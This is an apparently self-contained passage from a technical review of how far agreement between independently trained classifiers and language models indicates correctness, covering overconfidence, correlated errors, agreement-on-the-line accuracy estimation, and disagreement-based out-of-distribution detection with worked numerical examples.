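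Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up the pixel values in images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, because they contain values above the maximum of 1. When Hein and colleagues projected these inputs back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. But a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values in uniform noise above 1, so after projection most of these images must be nearly white, which makes them a poor model of a new animal or disease.

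### Drift towards a constant answer

Predictions on more natural unfamiliar inputs often become less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that these predictions tend to move towards the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data. If 70% of the training images are cats and 30% are dogs, the optimal constant solution is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" for every input.

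They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with changes such as blur, sketches in place of photographs, and new subtypes of the known classes. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant answer. The test on Amazon reviews probably exaggerates the effect, because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data.

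Their explanation is that a trained network's layers respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that familiar inputs use. The internal features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced nearly the constant answer.

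For the 70/30 example, a bias of 0.85 in favour of "cat" gives the right frequencies. Suppose the features of a familiar cat add 5 to the gap and those of a familiar dog subtract 5. If two unfamiliar inputs have features ten times weaker, one adding 0.5 and the other subtracting 0.5, the gaps are 1.35 and 0.35. The probabilities of "cat" are then 79% and 59%, so the classifier labels both inputs "cat".

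When the classes are equally common, the bias is zero and the gaps are 0.5 and −0.5. The probabilities are still close to the constant answer of 50%, but the labels differ. This may be why pretrained networks often show no single default label. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested two ImageNet networks on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the networks spread the images of each kind over many unrelated labels.

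*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives a similar drift for networks in neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of each class cluster around one point. With weight decay, inputs from out-of-distribution classes eventually all map to the origin of the feature space, where they carry no signal. The paper also proves that the average output over such a class is uniform, but its definition of "out-of-distribution" already requires the features to lie outside the directions the network uses. The average can also be uniform when individual inputs get confident but different labels.

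Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift towards a constant answer. Adversarially altered digits produced larger features than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

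### How far the two results conflict

The two results mostly concern different changes to the input:

| | Hein and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Proof, with experiments | Experiments, with proofs for simplified networks |
| Change to the input | Multiplication by an ever larger factor | New style, corruption or subtype, at an ordinary scale |
| Networks | ReLU and similar units | Common image and text networks, with high-dimensional inputs |
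| Outcome | One class approaches 100% | Probabilities tend towards the class frequencies |

Both can be true of the same network. For most of their theory, Kang and colleagues use ReLU networks without biases and inputs with a length of at most 1. In such a network, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. An unfamiliar image might have a gap of only 0.01 between its top two logits, but multiplying the image by 1,000 raises the gap to 10 and makes the confidence almost total.

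The evidence for the drift on valid images is mixed. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, an MNIST network's average top probability was 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on clothing and 46% on noise, which fits the drift well. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on its own test images, 76% on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100, 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10% of the constant answer, and it was higher on noise than on photographs of new objects. Hein and colleagues also found valid images, close to the noise images, that the networks classified with almost 100% confidence. The drift is therefore a tendency in average predictions, and networks can still make confident errors on individual inputs.

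### Agreement without correctness

If two models get little information from an input and their predictions drift towards the same unbalanced class frequencies, they may both label a fox "cat" because cats were common in training. A detector that relies on disagreement would miss the fox.

The default also depends on the training loss. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a constant prediction favours abstaining, which earns 0. This network did abstain more as images became less familiar, whereas an ordinary classifier, whose training examples never have abstaining as the right answer, almost never did. *TrustMix* (2026) lets the user choose the default by mixing a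 fallback prediction into a pretrained model's output as inputs move away from its training data. Two models with the same fallback would then agree on inputs far from that data.

Models can also agree because they share a bias. ReLU networks trained on x² between −1 and 4 continue roughly in a straight line beyond 4. A line that continues the slope at 4 reaches 64 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. Several such networks could agree closely and all be wrong. Rocha and colleagues report a related failure on an oscillating function, where ensembles of networks were confidently wrong about distant inputs, even though the exact rule could be recovered from the training data and used to compute the correct values.

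We can estimate how common shared errors are from D'Amour and colleagues' figures. Pairs of their ResNets agreed on 49% of ObjectNet images, but each network was right on only about 26%. Both can be right on at most 26% of the images, so they must have shared a wrong label on at least 23%. This means that at least about 47% of the labels they agreed on were wrong. For BiT, agreement was 75% and accuracy was 52%, so the networks again shared errors on at least 23% of images.

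Large language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Using models from different companies may not reduce this correlation much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across providers as within one.

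These results are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs, since models may share a wrong answer simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the errors shared by each pair of models with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident errors on difficult science questions, but notes that flawed questions could explain some of these errors. Its sample had only 46 questions, and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant.

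Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote, whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

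## When independently trained classifiers agree

The error rates of two classifiers limit how often they can disagree. If each is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, both are right on at least 80%, so they disagree on at most 20%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree. The disagreement rate therefore lies between zero and twice the error rate, whether or not the classifiers are smooth. Once the error rate reaches 50%, this bound no longer limits disagreement.

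Several groups have measured where trained classifiers fall within this range, first on familiar data and then on shifted data. Their test inputs belong to classes from the training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about new classes.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers in the same way on two separate samples from one dataset. On test data, the two agreed about as often as each was right:

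Pr[f₁(x) = f₂(x)] ≈ Pr[f₁(x) = y],

where y is the correct label. This is the agreement property. It held approximately for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and for decision trees on 92 small tasks from UCI, a public collection of datasets. Some of the kernel results deviated from it. The classifiers fitted their training data perfectly, but many did poorly on test data, and the property held for those too.

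In practice, two classifiers that are each right on half the inputs of a ten-class task agree on about half the inputs. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would both be right on 25% of inputs and share a wrong label on about 3%, so they would agree on only 28%. They might agree on far more than half if both had picked up the same quirks from similar data.

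Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement and accuracy match on average over the test set but often differ for a single input. Real inputs therefore don't divide as neatly as they do in a simple model that would also produce the average match. In that model, every classifier gets the "easy" inputs right and guesses at random on the "hard" ones. On a hard input with ten classes, a guess matches the correct label one time in ten, and it matches another classifier's guess just as often.

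One would expect two networks to agree much more when they learn from the same images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that they agree only slightly more. They varied the width, depth, batch size and other settings of residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and also tested convolutional and fully connected networks. For each setting they trained two copies that differed in some source of randomness. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

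| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When two runs shared their training images, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 10%, which can be measured without test labels, would then suggest an error of 10% to 13%. Across settings, R² between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85. It fell to around 0.7 among networks that all used data augmentation, or among networks that all didn't, so part of the fit comes from the difference between those two groups.

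### Arbitrary labels on new samples

Nakkiran and Bansal regard the agreement property as one case of a broader pattern, in which a classifier's labels on test data have nearly the same distribution as its labels on training data. Another case is directly relevant to step 2 of the smoothness argument. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "object", so the labels no longer showed which animals were cats, and then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". A network that fitted all these labels also labelled about 30% of the test cats "object", while its labels for other animals hardly changed.

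The arbitrary labels carried over to new members of the group in about the right proportion, which is close to what Țifrea and colleagues need from their models.

Smoothness doesn't seem to explain why the label proportions matched across the two samples. The network labeled roughly 70% of cats "animal" and 30% "object" in both, so its labels varied within the class. The match depended on whether the network could distinguish cats from other classes. A fully connected network, which separates cats from dogs poorly, did not reproduce the pattern.

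Țifrea and colleagues stop training their detectors early, before the networks fit all the arbitrary labels. Nakkiran and Bansal followed a network through training on CIFAR-10 images with random label changes. At each stage, the network gave each class about the same mix of labels on training images as on test images. Early stopping therefore weakens the learned pattern on both training inputs and new ones.

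However, the training set contained 5,000 cats, and the test cats came from the same source. A hospital's weekly batch might contain only a handful of X-rays showing a new disease, which may be too few for a network to learn what they have in common.

### Calibration as an explanation

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. Training a model many times with different random seeds produces an ensemble, in which the probability of a class is the share of runs that predict it. If the ensemble is calibrated, then, for example, 90% of the inputs that 90% of runs classify as "cat" are cats.

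Take a task with two classes, A and B, and consider all inputs for which 90% of runs predict A. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for 90% of them. A random run is wrong if it predicts A where B is correct, or B where A is correct:

expected error = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Two random runs disagree if the first predicts A and the second B, or the reverse:

expected disagreement = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

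The two numbers are equal because, among these inputs, the correct label has the same distribution as the prediction of one more run. The same holds for inputs on which 60% or 99% of runs predict A, so error and disagreement are also equal over the whole test set.

With more classes, let pₖ be the share of runs that predict class k, and qₖ the share of inputs with those predictions for which k is correct. Then

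expected disagreement = 1 − Σ pₖ² and expected error = 1 − Σ pₖqₖ,

and the two are equal if qₖ = pₖ for every class. Jiang and colleagues prove the equality under a weaker condition, which requires the probabilities to be right only on average over the classes.

The calculation also shows why the match can fail for a single input. Runs are wrong about one of these inputs 10% of the time if its correct label is A and 90% of the time if it is B, but two runs disagree 18% of the time in either case. The error rate equals 18% only when averaged over the group (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%).

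If calibration is imperfect, the gap between error and disagreement is at most the calibration error, measured by adding up the mismatches at all probability levels. This bound was loose in the experiments. For runs that differed in both images and initial weights, the gap was 0.012 and the calibration error 0.044. For runs that differed only in the order of the images, the gap was 0.033 and the calibration error 0.101. The two rose together, as one would expect from the theory.

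The proof is about averages over many runs, but in practice a single pair of networks is enough to estimate the error. This is surprising because an ensemble of only two networks is badly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.42 in all four settings. Jiang and colleagues infer that disagreement varies little from pair to pair, but do not fully explain why.

### The objection to the calibration argument

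Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem assumes almost everything it proves. The expected disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. It equals the actual error if the ensemble is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities are correct on average. This equality does not depend on separate training, since a single calibrated network would also satisfy it if one drew two random labels from its output probabilities and compared them.

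They also call the method circular. To know that the ensemble is calibrated on new data, one needs labels for that data, and with labels one could measure the error directly. Without labels, one has to assume that calibration on familiar data carries over.

Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the test images on which the networks agreed most, and the calibration error grew as they added images that caused more disagreement. The error was also larger on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but includes shrunken ImageNet photographs. The ensemble is therefore least reliable on inputs that cause a lot of disagreement, where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

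Suppose 90% of runs still predict A for some group of shifted inputs, but A is now correct for only 60% of those inputs. The disagreement rate is still 0.18, while the error rises to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The ObjectNet results of D'Amour and colleagues show a gap of this kind in real networks. Disagreement understated the error by 23 percentage points for both their ResNets and the more heavily pretrained BiT networks.

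Even so, Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The gap between error and disagreement levelled off even as calibration kept getting worse. Disagreement is therefore informative about error for some reason other than the one in the proof.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Nakkiran and Bansal report that their agreement property degrades on shifted inputs, but Jiang and colleagues found that it sometimes holds. They trained ResNet50 networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, using one style for training and the others for testing. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equalled error in all but three cases: training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on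 photographs.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a more regular pattern by comparing agreement on shifted data with agreement on familiar data, instead of with accuracy. They built on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, for many kinds of shift, networks' accuracies on familiar and shifted data lie on a straight line when plotted against each other after a probit transform. This transform, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

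Where accuracy behaves in this way, Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks does too:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.

The slope a and intercept b are also nearly the same as for accuracy. This match is useful because measuring agreement requires no labels. One can fit the line to the agreement between pairs of networks, using unlabelled shifted data, and then use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

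For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on ordinary images. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 81% on the foggy ones. The line through the actual accuracies, with a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, gives 80%.

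The same network would do worse on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same ten classes. The agreement line predicts an accuracy of 80% there, but the accuracy line gives 76%. Of the six shifts with strong correlations, only this one had significantly different slopes for the two lines.

A refined version of the method also uses how much each particular pair agrees on the shifted data. It estimates the average transformed accuracy of the pair there as

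Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a · [average Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement)].

For example, suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ordinary images, agree on 88% of them and agree on 78% of the foggy ones. The formula gives 0.77 + 0.870 × (1.28 − 1.17), or about 0.86, so the estimated accuracy on the foggy images is about 81%. With at least three networks, one can combine the equations for all pairs and solve for each network's accuracy.

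Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks of many architectures on each shift, except for ImageNetV2, where they used 50. The table compares the refined method with the simpler one of treating the agreement rate itself as the accuracy. Errors are averages in percentage points:

| Shifted test data | R² of the agreement line | Error, refined method | Error, raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
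| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| fMoW (satellite images from other years and regions) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (animals at other camera sites) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

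The paper describes the error as at most 2 points where the pattern holds, but its own figures for CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2 are higher. The last column shows that assuming disagreement equals error works poorly under distribution shift, even where agreement lies on a line.

The method fails on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where networks with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ widely in accuracy on shifted data. A user could notice this without labels, because the agreement rates are scattered too. This is an advantage over methods that give no sign of when they fail, though the user learns only that the estimate is unreliable.

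The pairs can also come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved copies of one network at intervals during training and compared them with one another. The resulting estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

No one has fully explained the pattern. Calibration alone would not explain it, because the pattern also holds for pairs with different architectures, whose agreement doesn't equal their accuracy. The pattern also seems specific to neural networks. On the foggy images, the accuracies of logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fall on the same line as those of neural networks, but the agreement between these classifiers follows a line with a different slope and intercept.

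### A wider test

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in exactly the right order of accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. The method based on agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 test sets, including 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.97 on ObjectNet.

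It also scored 0.979 on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, although the ensemble was poorly calibrated there. On ImageNet-R, where calibration was much better, it scored only 0.926. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement can predict performance without calibration.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, because ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. If three networks have error rates of 30%, 40% and 50% and disagreement rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, ranking them by disagreement gives the correct order, even though each disagreement rate is only half the error rate. Baek and colleagues' results for RxRx1 fit this explanation. Accuracy estimates from raw agreement were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 0.3 for their refined method.

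Pretraining makes agreement harder to interpret, because networks that start from the same weights may share biases that fine-tuning doesn't remove. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two architectures on PACS from three kinds of starting weights: supervised, MoCo (which learns from images without labels) and CLIP. Agreement ranked the models best when they started from supervised weights. But three other leading methods, including neighbourhood invariance, did better with MoCo weights than with supervised ones, and better still with CLIP.

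Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreement may match error more closely after supervised pretraining. That would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pretraining often improved the match on PACS. But both results come from this one small dataset, which has seven classes, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models in general.

### Choosing models by agreement

Someone who has several networks and no labels for the new data might use agreement to choose among them. Baek and colleagues propose using it only to check whether accuracy on familiar data is still a useful guide. If the networks' agreement on new data is linearly related to their agreement on familiar data, the same is probably true of their accuracy, so the network with the highest accuracy on familiar data is a good choice.

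A bolder rule would be to prefer the networks that agree most with the others on the new data. The reasoning is that an input has one correct label and many wrong ones, so networks that independently reach the same answer are probably right. This reasoning fails if the networks make the same mistakes. It is also much weaker with only two classes, because two networks that are both wrong about an input must agree.

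In the training data of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair. Yu and colleagues report that networks trained on this data tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Suppose four of five networks do this for every blond man, while the fifth has learned to use hair colour and is always right. The four agree with one another on every such photograph and the fifth disagrees with all of them, so a rule that favours agreement would reject the only correct network.

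The method in *ODP-Bench* had a rank correlation of only 0.16 on blond men. The correlation was negative on CheXpert, for chest X-rays of women who were ill (−0.53), and on Camelyon17 (−0.64), so choosing the models with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to select the worse ones. All three tasks have two classes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the method reached 0.82 on another two-class task, identifying toxic comments.

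Misleading correlations in the training data seem to matter more than the narrowness of the group. Yu and colleagues tested each PACS class separately. These groups are also narrow but lack such a strong misleading cue, and their rank correlations for agreement were between 0.68 and 0.92.

### When separate models have to agree

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that models trained on separate samples must agree under certain conditions. Their models predict numbers, and they define disagreement as the average squared difference on the training distribution:

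D(f₁, f₂) = average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))².

The proof compares the two models with a third, f̄, whose prediction is the average of theirs. If MSE is a model's mean squared error, then

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 · [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(f̄)].

For instance, suppose the correct value for an input is 10 and the models predict 9 and 13. Their squared errors are 1 and 9. The average prediction is 11, with a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 − 2) = 16, which is the square of the difference between 9 and 13.

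Averaging two models that differ a lot therefore always improves on them a lot. If no model of a suitable kind is much better than either of them, the two cannot differ much.

For neural networks, the average of two networks with n units each is itself a network with 2n units, since one can run the two side by side. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network with n units can reach. If both networks come within ε of R(n), then

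D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4 · [R(n) − R(2n) + ε].

Suppose doubling the networks' size would reduce the best possible error only from 0.100 to 0.099, and both networks are as good as their size allows. Then D is at most 0.004, so their predictions typically differ by at most about 0.06. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for regression trees and for two ways of combining many models.

The models can agree without being accurate. The error may stop falling while it is still high, and the models then agree because neither has learned a better prediction. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why 50 language models in a large study by Gorecki and Hardt agreed more often than they would have if their errors were random.

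A bound on the average squared difference D between two models' scores guarantees agreement on labels only if there is a margin, as in the radius formula. Suppose the models output a score between 0 and 1 and choose "cat" above 0.5. If every score is at least 0.1 from the threshold, the models' scores must be at least 0.2 apart on any input they label differently, so the squared difference there is at least 0.04. With D at most 0.004, they can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. But if one model scores every input 0.49 and the other scores every input 0.51, their labels always differ even though D is only 0.0004.

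The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. And it covers only inputs from the training distribution. The two linear models from the earlier example agree on all such inputs but output opposite labels at (1, −1).

### Agreement and smoothness

None of these studies tests whether smoothness causes agreement. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that "locality" explains their results. A classifier is local in this sense if its label for an input depends mainly on training examples that are close to the input in some suitable space. They prove a version of the agreement property for the nearest-neighbour rule under certain assumptions, but they did not measure locality in neural networks, where it remains an intuition.

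Their results show that the agreement property doesn't require a smooth score function. The outputs of decision trees and the nearest-neighbour rule are constant within each region and jump at the edges, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant when treated as scores. Yet the property holds approximately for the trees and provably, in some settings, for nearest neighbours.

High agreement doesn't show that classifiers are smooth. Adding narrow spikes to two classifiers makes them less smooth, but if the spikes change at most 0.1% of each classifier's labels on familiar inputs, the agreement rate on those inputs changes by at most 0.2 percentage points, however steep the spikes are.

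Yu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also used neighbourhood invariance, a measure of smoothness, to rank the same models. The table gives some of the rank correlations with accuracy:

| Shifted test data | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| FMoW | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| RxRx1 | 0.98 | −0.54 |
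| ImageNet-A (images that a leading model misclassified) | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | −0.51 |

If agreement predicted accuracy only because smoother networks are both more accurate and more alike, agreement and neighbourhood invariance should succeed and fail as predictors on the same data. They often do, but their results differ greatly on RxRx1 and ImageNet-A. The failure of neighbourhood invariance on RxRx1 may partly reflect the choice of alterations, since changes that are harmless in ordinary photographs might matter in microscope images. The ImageNet-A results are harder to explain this way, because more invariant networks did tend to be more accurate there, while agreement between networks was little help in identifying which ones were right.

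## Detecting novel inputs by disagreement between models

Models with low error rates cannot disagree often on familiar inputs, but nothing guarantees that they will disagree on novel ones, such as foxes. Whether a detector can rely on disagreement therefore depends largely on how the models are trained.

### Ordinary ensembles

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random seeds. Țifrea and colleagues tested ensembles of five such networks. The AUROC for detecting novel images was 0.92 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and house-number digits were the novel data, and 0.80 when five CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and the other five were novel. At the threshold that caught 95% of the novel images in the CIFAR-10 split, the detector also flagged 61% of the familiar ones.

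The training seed can greatly affect how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar images. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. The networks' accuracy ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but the share of OOD images missed by RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of a network's features, ranged from 47% to 85%. A detector that uses only the highest probability varied much less, missing 56% to 61% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

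These differences don't necessarily produce different labels. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many distinct labels five ImageNet models gave each image. The average was 1.05 on familiar images and 1.23 on OpenImages-O, which contains photographs of other classes. All five models therefore gave the same wrong label on at least 77% of the OpenImages-O photographs. To save computation, the researchers trained only the last two layers of each model on top of a shared pretrained network, so these models probably disagree less than fully separate ones would.

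### Entropy and disagreement as scores

There are two common ways to turn an ensemble's outputs into a detection score. One is to average the models' probabilities and compute the entropy of the result, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_c · ln p̄_c,

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c. The other is to compare the models in pairs and average the distances between their probabilities:

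disagreement = average over all pairs i, j of ½ · Σ |p_{i,c} − p_{j,c}|.

Suppose two models both give a photograph 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog". The entropy of their averaged probabilities is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and their disagreement is 0. If one model instead gives 100% for "cat" and the other 100% for "dog", the averaged probabilities and the entropy are the same, but the disagreement is 1.

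Raina (2025) explains in *Logit Disagreement* that the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term called mutual information, which measures how much the models differ. In the example, the 0.69 comes entirely from the models' individual entropies when both are undecided, and entirely from mutual information when they are certain of opposite labels.

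Raina notes that mutual information has detected OOD inputs less well than total entropy in practice. In theory it should do better, because total entropy is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even if the models agree about them completely. One likely reason for the weaker results is that ordinary models are often unsure about a novel input in the same way, and mutual information ignores this shared uncertainty because it measures only disagreement.

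Rubinstein and colleagues' results show how much information this can discard. Their disagreement score takes the highest probability that any model gives each class and adds these up, so it is 1 when all the models give identical probabilities and 5 when five models are each certain of a different label. They also divide by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking. For the ordinary ensemble on OpenImages-O, this score had an AUROC of 0.589, while the ensemble's confidence, measured by its highest averaged probability, had an AUROC of 0.911. A single model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.909, so the ensemble added almost nothing.

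Țifrea and colleagues compared entropy and pairwise disagreement on six pairs of familiar and novel data, both for ordinary ensembles and for their own method, Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD). Each ensemble had five models:

| Ensemble | Mean AUROC, entropy | Mean AUROC, disagreement | Mean TNR@95, entropy | Mean TNR@95, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
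| ERD | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The choice of score hardly affects ordinary ensembles but strongly affects ERD. The difference is largest with CIFAR-100 as familiar data and house numbers as novel data, where ERD's AUROC is 1.00 using disagreement but only 0.36 using entropy, which is worse than chance.

The number of classes may explain this. If five models are each certain of a different label for a novel image, the averaged prediction gives 20% to each of five classes, and its entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If all five spread their probability evenly over the same ten classes for a difficult but familiar image, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. The entropy score then ranks the familiar image as more novel, even though the models agree about it.

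### How ERD creates disagreement

ERD needs a labelled training set and an unlabelled pool that mixes familiar and novel inputs. In the experiment with half of CIFAR-10, the labelled set contains 20,000 photographs of five classes, including cats, cars and deer. The pool contains 2,500 photographs of these classes and 2,500 of the other five, including dogs and trucks, and the method doesn't know which are which. It works as follows:

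1. Train a classifier on the labelled set in the usual way.
2. Make several copies of it and choose a different known label for each copy, such as "cat" for model 1 and "car" for model 2.
3. For each copy, give every image in the pool the chosen label, whatever it shows.
4. Fine-tune the copy on the labelled set together with the relabelled pool.
5. Keep the version from the point in training where accuracy on a separate set of familiar images was highest.
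6. Flag a new input if the average pairwise disagreement between the models exceeds a threshold.

Model 1 is now trained on deer with two different labels. The labelled set has about 4,000 deer labelled "deer", and the pool has about 500 labelled "cat", so about 11% of all the deer have the wrong label. The dogs in the pool are all labelled "cat", and the labelled set has no dogs with a different label. Networks usually learn a consistent pattern before they memorise exceptions, so the model learns to call dogs "cat" before it learns to call some deer "cat".

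When the model starts to fit the wrong labels on deer, it also mislabels some deer in the validation set, and validation accuracy falls. Stopping training when validation accuracy peaks therefore prevents the model from fitting most of the wrong labels on familiar images. If training continued, the models would disagree on familiar images too, and the detector would raise more false alarms.

Stopping at the peak works less well for near-OOD data. The models usually learned the assigned label on far-OOD images within one pass through the data. On the split CIFAR-10, validation accuracy began to fall after about eight passes, before the models had learned the assigned label on all the novel images. Because dogs look so much like cats, a model whose assigned label is "car" has trouble labeling a dog as a car. Some novel images therefore produce little disagreement even in the pool.

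### What the proof covers

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a simple network and tightly clustered data. Their Proposition A.1 treats the labelled set and the relabelled pool as one dataset that divides into K clusters, each with a centre of length 1. Its main conditions are:

- Every input lies within a distance ε of its cluster's centre.
- The centres of clusters with different labels are at least 2ε apart.
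- The clusters have similar sizes.
- Novel inputs do not share a cluster with familiar inputs of any class except the one whose label the model assigns to the pool.
- At most a share ρ of the labels in any cluster are wrong, where ρ ≤ δ/8 and δ is at most 2 divided by the number of classes minus one.
- ε ≤ α · δ · λ² / K², where α is a constant and λ measures how well the network can tell the centres apart.

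The network has one hidden layer that must be wide enough, and gradient descent trains only that layer. With high probability over the random initial weights, after

T = c · ‖C‖² / λ

steps, where c is a constant and C is the table of cluster centres, the network outputs the correct label for the labelled inputs and the assigned label for the novel inputs in the pool. It does not fit the wrong labels on familiar inputs.

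The proposition follows from an earlier theorem by Li and colleagues about label noise. The theorem states that at time T the network gives a cluster's main label to every point within ε of that cluster's centre. The guarantee therefore covers a new dog only if it lies within ε of the centre of a cluster of dogs from the pool.

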